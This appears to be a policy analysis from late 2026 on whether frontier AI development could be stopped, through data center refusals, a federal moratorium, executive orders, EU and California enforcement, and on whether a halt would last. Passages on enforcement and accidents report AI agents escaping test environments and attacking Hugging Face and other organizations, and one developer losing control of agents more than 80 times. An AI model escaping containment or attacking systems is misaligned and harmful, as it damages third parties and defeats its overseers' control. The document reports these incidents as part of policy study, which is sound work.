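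These totals make opposition look more effective than it is, because a project delayed by three months counts as much as one that is never built. An earlier report, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, listed $18 billion of projects that opponents had blocked and $46 billion that they had delayed over about two years. If the same proportions held in the first half of 2026, opponents blocked about $56 billion of the $198 billion total, though the proportions may well have changed. The values also come from developers' own announcements, which tend to favor large figures.

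Power is a better measure of what AI companies lose. The news site Heatmap counted at least 25 projects canceled in 2025 after local opposition. Together they would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts. That is a large loss of compute if the developers would otherwise have built the projects and have not built them elsewhere.

Some have. In October 2025 Microsoft abandoned a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. Three months later the neighboring village of Mount Pleasant approved 15 more data center buildings for the company. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* says that after pushback in Memphis, a project moved across the state line to Mississippi, where people breathe the same air. The institute, which campaigns for a national moratorium, uses the move to argue that local ones aren't enough. The company behind the project, Elon Musk's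 xAI, also kept its data centers in Memphis.

Other developers kept the site but changed the project. Tucson's city council voted unanimously in August 2025 not to annex the land for Project Blue, a data center that would have received city water. The developer switched to a cooling system that uses little water and continued under the surrounding county's rules. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, a developer cut its plan from 84 buildings to 12, but the county board still rejected it. Google instead withdrew its plan for Indianapolis in September 2025, just before the city council was due to vote on it.

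A town that refuses a data center may back down if the developer sues. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, declined to rezone farmland for a 1.4-gigawatt data center campus that OpenAI and Oracle planned to use. The developer sued, and the township, which has only a few thousand residents, settled within weeks and let the project go ahead. Lawsuits can also help opponents. In August 2025 a Virginia judge struck down the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a plan for 37 data centers in Prince William County, because the county had not given proper public notice.

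These cases are too few to show how often each outcome occurs. But the two large campuses with a known frontier customer, xAI's in Mississippi and OpenAI's in Michigan, both went ahead. The companies that need gigawatts of power also have the most money to spend on lawyers, payments and alternative sites.

### How much would they have to refuse?

We assume that a leading training site needs 1.2 gigawatts of power. That is the planned capacity of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest built for AI so far.

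At the start of 2026, developers worldwide planned to open 140 data center projects that year, with a total capacity of at least 16 gigawatts. Only 5 gigawatts was under construction, mostly in the United States, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026), which drew on a report by the research firm Sightline Climate. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported no sign of construction on the other 11 gigawatts.

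If the authorities had refused every project that had not been started, they would have removed 69 percent of the planned capacity, far more than opponents have achieved anywhere. The remaining 5 gigawatts, already under construction, would still equal four sites the size of Abilene. To leave less than one such site, the authorities would also have had to stop more than three-quarters of that construction. These figures cover only the data centers due to open in one year.

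Texas alone could make the refusals elsewhere irrelevant. Data centers account for about 427 of the 474 gigawatts requested there. Most of those requests are surely speculative, since developers often apply in several places for one project. But Texas would have to refuse more than 99.7 percent of the capacity requested for data centers to leave less than 1.2 gigawatts.

Opponents' chances are slightly better than the averages suggest. The 140 projects averaged about 114 megawatts, so only a few can have been big enough for frontier training on their own, and opponents could concentrate on those. Companies can respond by linking smaller sites, as Google did when it trained its early Gemini models across more than one data center, although this makes training more complicated.

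Opponents could also gain leverage over time. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the power needed for a frontier training run roughly doubles each year. At that rate, a site would need 4.8 gigawatts in two years, nearly as much as all the capacity under construction in early 2026. Few places have that much spare power, and a refusal by one of them would hinder a national push far more than it does now.

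Shortages of power and grid equipment also delay projects, without any political decision. Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of the 2026 projects to be late, and *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists limited power, equipment shortages and community opposition among the causes. These shortages make political refusals more effective, since a developer that loses a site with a grid connection may wait years for another. But the refusals would still only slow companies down, and a halt would need almost every state to refuse at once.

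### Power without the grid

A developer that can't get a grid connection can build its own power plant. xAI did this in Memphis, bringing in dozens of gas turbines so it could start before the utility was ready. On-site generation removes the utility's veto, but the environmental regulator then has to approve the plant's exhaust. Neighbors may also object. Memphis residents feared that the turbines would worsen already bad air, and Brookings notes that the civil rights group NAACP sued xAI. New gas turbines are also in short supply, and buyers can wait years for large ones.

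States could block this route by refusing air permits as well as grid connections, as New York's order does for its largest data centers. They have less authority over federal land. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee, for AI data centers and power plants. Local zoning boards generally can't veto what the federal government does on its own land, though a large data center there may still need lines and power from a local utility.

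None of the 2026 state pauses would shut data centers that are already running, and Brookings expects moratoria not to slow projects already under way. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, an average of about 20 gigawatts. A 1.2-gigawatt training run would need 6 percent of that average. Much of the older space is unsuitable for AI, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft could free up suitable space by moving or turning away other customers.

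Data center operators could also replace their computers with newer ones without needing anything from a town. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips do about 40 percent more computing per unit of energy each year. If that continued, a data center limited to the same amount of electricity could do about 2.7 times as much computing after three years. Withholding new power would greatly slow the growth of compute but not stop it.

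To stop that, someone would have to cut off electricity to buildings that already have it. A 2025 Texas law requires new customers that use at least 75 megawatts to install equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency. But the law is meant to prevent blackouts, and the data centers get their power back once the emergency ends.

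## Could a law, a regulator or a court order a halt?

Towns and utilities can refuse new data centers only within their own territory. A federal law could cover every state and apply to AI models as well as data centers. But AI development is allowed unless a law stops it, so the House, the Senate and the president would normally all have to accept a halt. Regulators, judges and the president can each act with less agreement from others, though they have less power over a whole industry.

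### How many votes would a ban take?

A bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 senators to end a filibuster, and then either the president's signature or two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

The new Congress first meets in January 2027. Mary Peltola's win in Alaska brought the Democrats to 56 Senate seats, counting two independents, as Stevenson reported in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* NBC News expects the Democrats to hold 259 House seats.

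| Step | Votes needed at full attendance | Democrats | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | none |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

A united Democratic party could get a ban to President Trump's desk with the votes of four Republican senators. Trump wants more data centers and would presumably veto it. The veto would stand even if ten of the 44 Republican senators voted to override it, because 34 senators are enough to sustain a veto.

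If the Democrats abolished the filibuster, they would no longer need those first four votes, but they would still have to overcome the veto. Sarah Binder, a political scientist whom Stevenson interviewed, thinks a bill moderate enough to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more, since few senators sit near the ideological middle. That would bring an override within reach. But a ban on building AI data centers is not moderate, and it would probably lose some Democrats too.

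Congress could also put a ban into a spending bill, so that Trump could reject it only by letting parts of the government shut down. Republicans tried this tactic against Barack Obama's health care law in 2013, Trump used it to seek a border wall in 2018, and Democrats used it to seek health insurance subsidies in 2025. Each attempt led to a long shutdown and failed to secure its main demand.

Congress overrode one of the ten vetoes of Trump's first term, in January 2021, to enact the annual defense bill. Large majorities in both parties supported that bill, and no AI ban has close to that much support.

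### The federal moratorium bill

A bill in Congress would stop data center construction nationwide. Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the Senate on March 25, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it with him. It went to the Commerce Committee. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

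The ban would cover any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It would also cover any site above 20 megawatts that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or that cools its hardware with liquid. Both features are typical of AI equipment. OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene is 60 times the 20-megawatt threshold.

The bill would ban new and ongoing construction and bar owners from upgrading existing sites. It would go much further than most state and local moratoria, which don't apply to unfinished projects. The ban on upgrades would probably stop owners from replacing old chips with better ones.

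Even this bill would not order a halt, because companies could still train models in the data centers they already have. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), described the aim as slowing AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up." The supply of compute would mostly stop growing, but developers would keep finding ways to get more out of it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, the same computers could do the work of eight times as many after two years. But the trend might not continue, because researchers need compute to find the improvements.

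To lift the ban, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that require federal approval before AI products are released, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the industry's wealth with the public. Those laws would also have to ensure that new data centers create union jobs, receive no subsidies, are built only where the affected communities agree, and do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment. One of the laws would have to expressly end the ban.

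No Congress can bind a later one, so a future majority could ignore the conditions and repeal the ban. But repeal would need the House, the Senate and the president, and 41 senators could block it with a filibuster. If the ban ever became law, the veto points that now protect the companies would protect it instead, and it could last as long as California's nuclear moratorium has.

The bill would also forbid exports of chips and computers for AI use to any country without comparable laws. This ban would begin on the day the bill became law, before the United States had passed the laws that other countries were supposed to match, so hardly any country would qualify at first.

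Enforcement looks weak by comparison. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines for building anyway. The secretary also works for the president, so passing a ban over the president's objections may not be enough to make it work. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the video app's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and kept extending that order for a year until investors took over the business.

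Courts would be a smaller obstacle. Developers would probably argue that the government owed them compensation for land they could no longer build on. But in 2002 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe automatically required compensation. An open-ended ban would be easier to challenge.

### The arguments over the ban

Most lawmakers in both parties rejected a moratorium when Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill, according to *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026). Four months later, Brookings still found little support for it in Congress. But by then Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had called for a national moratorium. He is in line to chair the committee from January and could give such a bill a hearing. The Cato Institute, a libertarian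 think tank, also counts the Republicans Josh Hawley and Nancy Mace among those who want some federal limit on data centers. Hawley would be one of the eleven Republican senators needed to override a veto.

Cato calls a moratorium a "sledgehammer". It argues that data centers also serve cloud storage and future technologies such as quantum computing, and that studies do not clearly show that they raise electricity prices. It would rather reform energy policy to make power more plentiful. That might satisfy people worried about their bills, but it would make things worse for people worried about AI itself, because cheap power would help companies build faster.

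Cato also objects that the federal government should not decide what to build on individual plots of land. The AI Now Institute replies that the effects are not local, since one town's data center can raise bills for every customer of the same utility. This is a good answer about electricity, but it supports shared rules for a utility's whole region more directly than it supports a national ban. The institute wants federal limits that leave states free to be stricter. It also asks for a "time-bound" moratorium but praises the Sanders bill, which has no end date.

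Brookings is more sympathetic but thinks a pause achieves little unless governments use it to gather data and write rules. It says companies disclose too little for anyone to measure the effects. The bill partly addresses this by requiring quarterly public reports on each AI data center's power, water, emissions, noise and jobs. Brookings also warns that longer and broader bans could cause large financial losses. This is probably true and helps explain why members of Congress hesitate.

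The most common objection in Washington is competition with China. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed that a moratorium would be a "surrender flag" and refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China". Sanders's office presents the export ban as the answer to a global race. The bill's findings also quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as willing to support slowing down if others did too, but an American law can't meet that condition by itself.

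### Bills about the models themselves

A law could instead regulate training directly, but the main federal proposals on frontier models stop well short of a ban. The FRONTIER Act would require disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. A bill that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of the largest models to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before release, with penalties of at least $1 million a day.

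Mandatory approval before release, which the Sanders bill demands as a condition, would be stronger. A company would need government permission to release a product, as a drug maker does, so an undecided agency would block it. But companies could still train models and use them internally without approval. The OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on unreleased experimental models.

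Smith thinks the midterms could lead to a federal standard for AI and tougher oversight. Each would need Trump's consent or many Republican votes, so the most likely standard is one the industry can accept.

### What could a president order alone?

A president can issue an order without a vote, but usually needs an existing law to support it. The strongest candidate is the Defense Production Act, which officials threatened to use against Anthropic. Its powers are meant for national defense, and in November 1951 Harry Truman's administration used them to ban the manufacture of color television sets, to free materials and engineers for the Korean War. CBS, the main company affected, accepted the order, and the government lifted it in March 1953.

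So a president has stopped a new consumer technology before without a new act of Congress. A similar order today might reserve AI chips for military use. The president would have to argue that this served national defense, which is awkward if the aim is to have less advanced AI, and the companies would sue. In 1952 Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, without relying on any statute, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months.

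A president could also restrict chip imports on national security grounds, or refuse federal land and permits for data centers. But developers could keep using the chips they already have.

Executive orders are easy to undo. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued one that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs. President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A halt by executive order would last only as long as presidents supported it, whereas ending a halt set by law would also require Congress to act.

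### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test models, and require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide sales.

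Two incidents gave the AI Office a reason to use these powers. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

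Some lawyers doubt that the act applies before a model goes on the market, because it exempts research and testing up to that point. The Commission can reasonably reply that the act also requires developers to deal with risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, not just from its sale. A court may have to decide which provision prevails. If the exemption does, the Commission will have more power over selling a model than over training it.

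Even the maximum fine, 3% of the previous year's sales, would not stop a large developer. It equals about 11 days of that year's sales, and a company growing as fast as Anthropic would now take in that much in fewer days.

European regulators can quickly cut a developer off from a market. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI changed its privacy notices and gave users more control over their data. OpenAI kept developing models throughout. A Europe-wide ban would cost a developer far more than the Italian one did, but an American company could still train its next model in Texas and sell it elsewhere.

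The Commission also has to consider Washington's reaction. Trump threatened trade penalties when the Commission fined Google 2.95 billion euros in September 2025 over its advertising business. The Commission may well insist on better containment and testing, as its questions already suggest, but it has given no sign of wanting to end frontier development.

### What the states want from OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued OpenAI on November 16. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were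 dangerous, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. OpenAI had told the office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta did not have to wait for the legislature because the state is relying on old laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

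If a court counted each loss of control as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would come to about $400,000, which OpenAI could easily pay. But courts can also count every misleading statement to the public as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. A penalty that large would be a significant expense for OpenAI but wouldn't threaten the company.

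The court-ordered changes matter more, because a judge can effectively close a service by setting a standard it can't meet. In July 2001 a federal judge told Napster, which let people share music files, to stay offline until it could block every song it had no right to distribute. Napster said its filter caught 99.4 percent of them. An appeals court lifted the order a week later, but Napster never restored its free service and went bankrupt in 2002. Its users moved to other file-sharing programs.

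A California judge could similarly bar OpenAI from training or testing its most capable models until it proved that they could not escape. OpenAI would find that hard to prove after more than 80 failures. Such an order is the most likely way for one of these suits to stop frontier training, but it would apply only to OpenAI. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri complained that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major developer has found. If he is right, California could bring similar cases against the other developers, though each case would need its own evidence.

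Bonta doesn't appear to want a halt. His complaint praises AI's potential for science, medicine and the economy, and asks for safe development. Public nuisance cases can also take many years. Santa Clara County sued lead paint makers in 2000, other California governments joined, and the last companies settled for $305 million in 2019. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but only if convinced that waiting for a trial is too dangerous.

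At least eight other states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's treatment of children and vulnerable adults. Boone reports allegations that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. Court orders to address these allegations would change how the chatbot behaves and who can use it, but OpenAI could comply with all of them and still train a more capable model.

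### A lawsuit against slowing down

Companies could also agree among themselves to stop, but antitrust law makes this risky. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that companies did not need to wait for a waiver to work on safety.

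The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back a better product could easily count. But the suit may well fail, because the subscribers have to show that an agreement existed. Similar public statements are weak evidence of one, and companies may lawfully lobby together for a government-imposed pause.

A real agreement would be much harder to defend. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would be making nearly the same argument as the society. They would also face damages of three times any loss they had caused.

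Antitrust law matters here because Anthropic apparently won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Any customer who can show a loss, any state attorney general or the federal government may sue over a joint slowdown, and nobody can approve one on behalf of them all. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption for AI safety talks but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would reassure the companies about federal lawsuits but not about private ones.

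A president who favored a slowdown might have a way around antitrust law. The Defense Production Act lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defense, and gives the companies a defense against antitrust claims. Officials used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Nobody has tried it for a slowdown, and a court might doubt that building less AI counts as national defense. But only a few companies and the executive branch would have to agree, far fewer parties than for a law.

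### Would a serious accident change enough votes?

The Hugging Face break-in is the best evidence so far of a loss of control. According to Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint, about 1,200 agents took part in a message board, and some 700 of them went on to attack the platform, taking roughly 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days.

The reaction was quick but limited. OpenAI announced the break-in on July 21. Two days later, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced their bill, and one of them cited the break-in to justify it. More than four months later, Congress had not passed the bill. California and the European Commission opened inquiries. On September 25, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models, which ended on October 1. A frontier developer can evidently stop training when it chooses to, but a pause of less than a week is too short to show what a developer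 would lose in a longer one.

None of this is strong evidence of how Congress would react to a disaster, because the break-in did no visible harm to ordinary people. Nuclear accidents are better evidence. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators stopped licensing new plants for about a year, but the House rejected a six-month moratorium on construction permits by a wide margin. After Fukushima in 2011, the German parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by 2022.

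Germany was already close to phasing out nuclear power before Fukushima. An earlier government had legislated a phase-out, and Chancellor Angela Merkel had extended the reactors' lives only the year before the accident. Fukushima's main effect was to change her mind, and her coalition followed. In Japan, where the accident happened, the prime minister also wanted a phase-out but could not get one. The effect of an accident apparently depends a good deal on where the veto players stood beforehand.

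In Washington, Trump's opinion would matter most. If an accident changed his mind, a ban would need only 60 senators and a House majority, and Republicans would find it easier to vote for. If it didn't, opponents of AI would still need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to defy him. An accident could also strengthen the case for building more capable AI, because after a large cyberattack by AI agents, many people would want it to defend against the next one.

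Public alarm after an accident may fade before Congress finishes a bill, so a law already in force could matter more than votes won afterwards. In March 2019, three days after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, the Federal Aviation Administration used its existing powers to ground the aircraft in the United States. The grounding lasted 20 months, until Boeing had fixed the planes. No federal agency has a comparably clear power over AI models. Congress could create one before an accident, and members might be more willing to let an agency suspend a dangerous model than to ban new models.

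## Would a halt in one country last?

Suppose Congress gave an agency the power to stop frontier AI development in the United States, and the agency used it. The halt could still fail if the work continued in another country or a later government reversed it.

### Building abroad

American companies already build AI data centers abroad, and in 2025 they announced several very large ones:

| Company | Place | Plan |
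|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and partners | Abu Dhabi | 1 gigawatt, on a campus meant to reach 5 |
| Microsoft | United Kingdom | $30 billion by 2028, half of it capital spending |
| Microsoft | India | $17.5 billion over four years |
| Google | Visakhapatnam, India | $15 billion over five years |

These plans are small compared with the companies' total spending. Google's five-year budget for Visakhapatnam equals about four weeks of its 2026 capital spending. But to escape a halt, a company would only have to move its training, and the Abu Dhabi campus, if fully built, could hold four training sites the size of OpenAI's in Abilene.

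Whether companies could escape a halt by moving abroad depends on who ordered it. The Cato Institute warns that restrictions could force developers of the most advanced AI to move to regions with enough data centers. That is a real risk if towns and states impose the restrictions, because they can't control what a company builds in India. But the federal government could refuse to license chip exports, and Congress could forbid American companies to train frontier models anywhere, much as sanctions laws already bind them abroad. Individual researchers could still resign and join a foreign developer.

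### How far behind is China?

The closest foreign developers are Chinese, and many of them release open-weight models. Anyone can run a copy of such a model because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days after a publicly available closed model each open-weight model reached the same score on an index of tests. On December 3 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were also months behind when they came out, by 71 to 130 days.

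Other estimates vary. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models may be heading toward a gap of up to nine months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging every model by a single set of tests, because each test reflects what mattered when it was written. Raschka's figures also leave out unreleased American models, which could make the true gap larger, and Chinese models with private weights, which could make it smaller.

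American export controls are meant to widen the gap. They can stop Chinese companies from legally buying the best chips in bulk, which makes large training runs in China slower and more expensive. They can't take back chips already in China or stop Huawei from improving its own, and smugglers get some chips through. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Chinese companies can also rent computers in third countries. Chip controls don't restrict distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation as a separate pressure on Chinese developers.

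### Would a rival's progress force a restart?

If American developers stopped and Chinese developers kept up their present pace, the best Chinese models would match today's best public American ones in about three months and then pull ahead. American officials would worry about foreign hackers and soldiers with better AI than America's, and American companies would lose customers. The politicians who had supported the halt would find it hard to defend. Chinese advances were already putting pressure on American AI policy in July, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), while American companies were still building as fast as they could.

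The usual reply is that a three-month lag shows how quickly Chinese developers can follow, which is easier than leading because followers can see which methods worked and can distill the leaders' models. If the leaders stopped improving, Chinese developers could reach today's level by copying but would then have nothing better to copy.

If Chinese developers took 93 days to catch up and then advanced at a third of their present pace, a year-long American halt would leave them ahead by about 91 days' worth of progress at today's speed, roughly as far as they are behind now. If they kept up their present pace, they would be ahead by 272 days' worth. Nobody knows which pace is more realistic, because Chinese developers have never had to lead for long. Either way, a halt of a few months would set the United States back much less than a halt of several years.

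Supporters of a pause also hope it would lead to an agreement. The history of nuclear testing offers some support for both sides. Sweden proposed a moratorium on tests at the United Nations in January 1957, as Jonter notes, and from late 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. So a rival's progress, or fear of it, can end a pause almost at once. But in June 1963 President John F. Kennedy promised that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere, and eight weeks later the three governments signed a treaty banning them.

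That treaty left out underground tests, mainly because the governments could not agree on inspections. A training run is more like an underground test than an atmospheric one. Satellites can find a large data center, but from outside it is hard to tell whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An agreement on AI would therefore probably need inspectors, or monitoring equipment inside the buildings, from the start.

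### Could an ally's AI replace a country's own?

A halt in one country would not be enough to protect people who fear advanced AI itself, because a model trained in China could escape human control or help someone build a weapon just as well as an American one. An American halt would still help them, because the companies closest to building dangerous AI would have stopped. Swedes who opposed the bomb, by contrast, got what they wanted when Sweden gave up its program, whatever China or France did.

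Access to an ally's AI could reassure a country much as the presumed American nuclear umbrella reassured Swedish officers. Most rich countries already rely on American models, so a government that stopped frontier development at home could still use AI. Similarly, Italy became one of Europe's largest consumers of its neighbors' nuclear power after closing its own reactors, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026).

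An ally can use this kind of dependence to apply pressure, though. Jonter describes how Sweden got permission to buy and manufacture American missiles, which gave Washington leverage when it argued against a Swedish bomb. Controlling access to AI would give an ally even more leverage, because hospitals and banks may use a model every day, whereas a nuclear guarantee matters mainly in a crisis. Open-weight models are a partial safeguard, and Sweden had no equivalent. A country with its own copy of Ergo can keep using it whatever Washington decides, but would be about six months behind.

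Relying on an ally's AI would not help the United States, which has no ally with better AI. It also works only if somebody keeps developing AI, so it could let many countries drop out without making AI less dangerous.

### How Sweden and Italy returned to nuclear power

A halt can also end because voters or politicians change their minds. European bans on civil nuclear power show how that happens and how long it takes.

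In October 1978 the Swedish prime minister, Thorbjörn Fälldin of the Centre Party, resigned over nuclear power. Narbrough's *Nuclear power divides Swedish coalition* reports that his coalition partners had refused to hold a referendum and that his party wanted to stop funding a third reactor at Forsmark. Sweden held a referendum in March 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. All three options on the ballot would eventually have ended nuclear power. The winning option received 39.1 percent of the vote, against 38.7 percent for the strictest. It allowed utilities to finish the reactors they were building and then phase out all reactors gradually. Parliament set 2010 as the deadline.

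Sweden's utilities finished building their reactors and ended up with twelve. By 2010 they had closed only two, and that June parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. Six still run and supply about 30 percent of the country's electricity.

Lifting the ban did not bring new reactors quickly. Parliament approved state loans and price guarantees for them in 2025. A year later the government decided to take a 60 percent stake in Videberg Kraft, a company that plans three small reactors, and may invest up to a further 34.3 billion kronor. The first reactor should start in the mid-2030s, about 25 years after the vote that allowed it, according to World Nuclear News' *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft* (2026). Energy Minister Ebba Busch said Sweden could not depend on the weather or on foreign powers for its energy, according to Hürriyet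 Daily News' *Swedish gov't to take direct stake in new nuclear reactors*.

Opposition to nuclear power among the main parties has largely disappeared. Both candidates for prime minister supported more nuclear power before the September 2026 election (B.T., 2026, *Svenske statsministerkandidater taler varmt om mere atomkraft*). In November, Fälldin's own Centre Party agreed to join a government that will continue the expansion (Cunnane, 2026, *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus*). A government inquiry has also proposed compensating companies if politicians close their reactors, which would make another policy reversal more expensive (Regeringskansliet, 2026, *Utredning föreslår ny ersättning för kärnkraft som avvecklas*).

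Italy held its first referendum on nuclear power in November 1987, a year and a half after the Chernobyl disaster. Voters repealed three laws, which had let a committee of ministers choose sites when regions failed to, paid towns that accepted plants, and let the state electricity company join nuclear projects abroad. The repeals did not formally ban reactors, but governments treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and the last two plants closed in 1990. Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to bring nuclear power back in 2008, but 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in a second referendum in 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident.

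In September 2026 the Italian Senate approved a new return to nuclear power by 81 votes to 51 (World Nuclear News, *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power*, 2026). The law gives the government a year to write rules for licensing, safety, waste and sites, but it doesn't authorize any reactors. ABC News cites a June survey in which about 55 percent of Italians supported new kinds of nuclear plants, with support highest among people too young to remember Chernobyl. The government hopes to produce nuclear power by 2034, but *Ritorno al nucleare* (Limoncelli, 2026) reports that Italians are already debating a third referendum.

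### Why some bans lasted longer

| Country | Decision | Reactors | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1978: 50.5 percent voted against opening a finished plant | none ever ran | ban in force |
| Sweden | 1980: phase-out, later set for 2010 | six of twelve still run | preparing to build |
| Italy | 1987 and 2011 votes | all closed by 1990 | writing rules for new ones |
| Germany | 2011: parliament voted to close them all | all closed by April 2023 | ban in force |
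| Switzerland | 2017: 58 percent voted for a law barring new ones | four still run | vote due on lifting the ban |

The size of the majority doesn't decide how long a ban lasts. Austria's ban on nuclear power has lasted 48 years after a very close vote, while Italy's parliament moved to undo a 94 percent vote after 15 years. Whether a country still has running reactors seems to matter more. Austria had no nuclear operators or workforce to campaign for a return, and it added the ban to its constitution in 1999. Sweden kept half its reactors and the people who knew how to run them. But Italy had no working reactors after 1990 and still tried to return to nuclear power twice, so removing the industry does not guarantee that a ban will hold.

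Switzerland's ban on new nuclear reactors will stay if voters reject a new law that would lift it. Parliament supports the change, but the Greens, the Social Democrats, the Green Liberals and several organizations campaigned against it, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Al via la campagna referendaria contro il ritorno al nucleare* (2026). In October the government confirmed 78,922 valid signatures for a referendum (Corriere del Ticino, *Legge federale sull’energia nucleare, referendum riuscito*, 2026), well above the 50,000 needed.

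Germany is gradually making its nuclear shutdown permanent by dismantling the plants. A group of former plant managers and other experts wrote to the government in June that restarting reactors was technically feasible (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). But the last three reactors to close all have dismantling permits, and the work is under way (Bundestag, *Bundesregierung äußert sich zum Stand des AKW-Rückbaus*, 2026).

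### What would a halted AI industry keep?

An AI developer under a ban would probably keep its data centers, because customers would still want to use the existing models. It could switch those computers back to training within days. OpenAI's pause in September ended in less than a week, whereas Sweden will have waited about 25 years for a reactor. The nearest equivalent to dismantling reactors would be a ban on new AI chips, which would leave little modern hardware after a decade because servers wear out. But factories would keep making advanced chips for phones and other computers, and could return to AI chips later.

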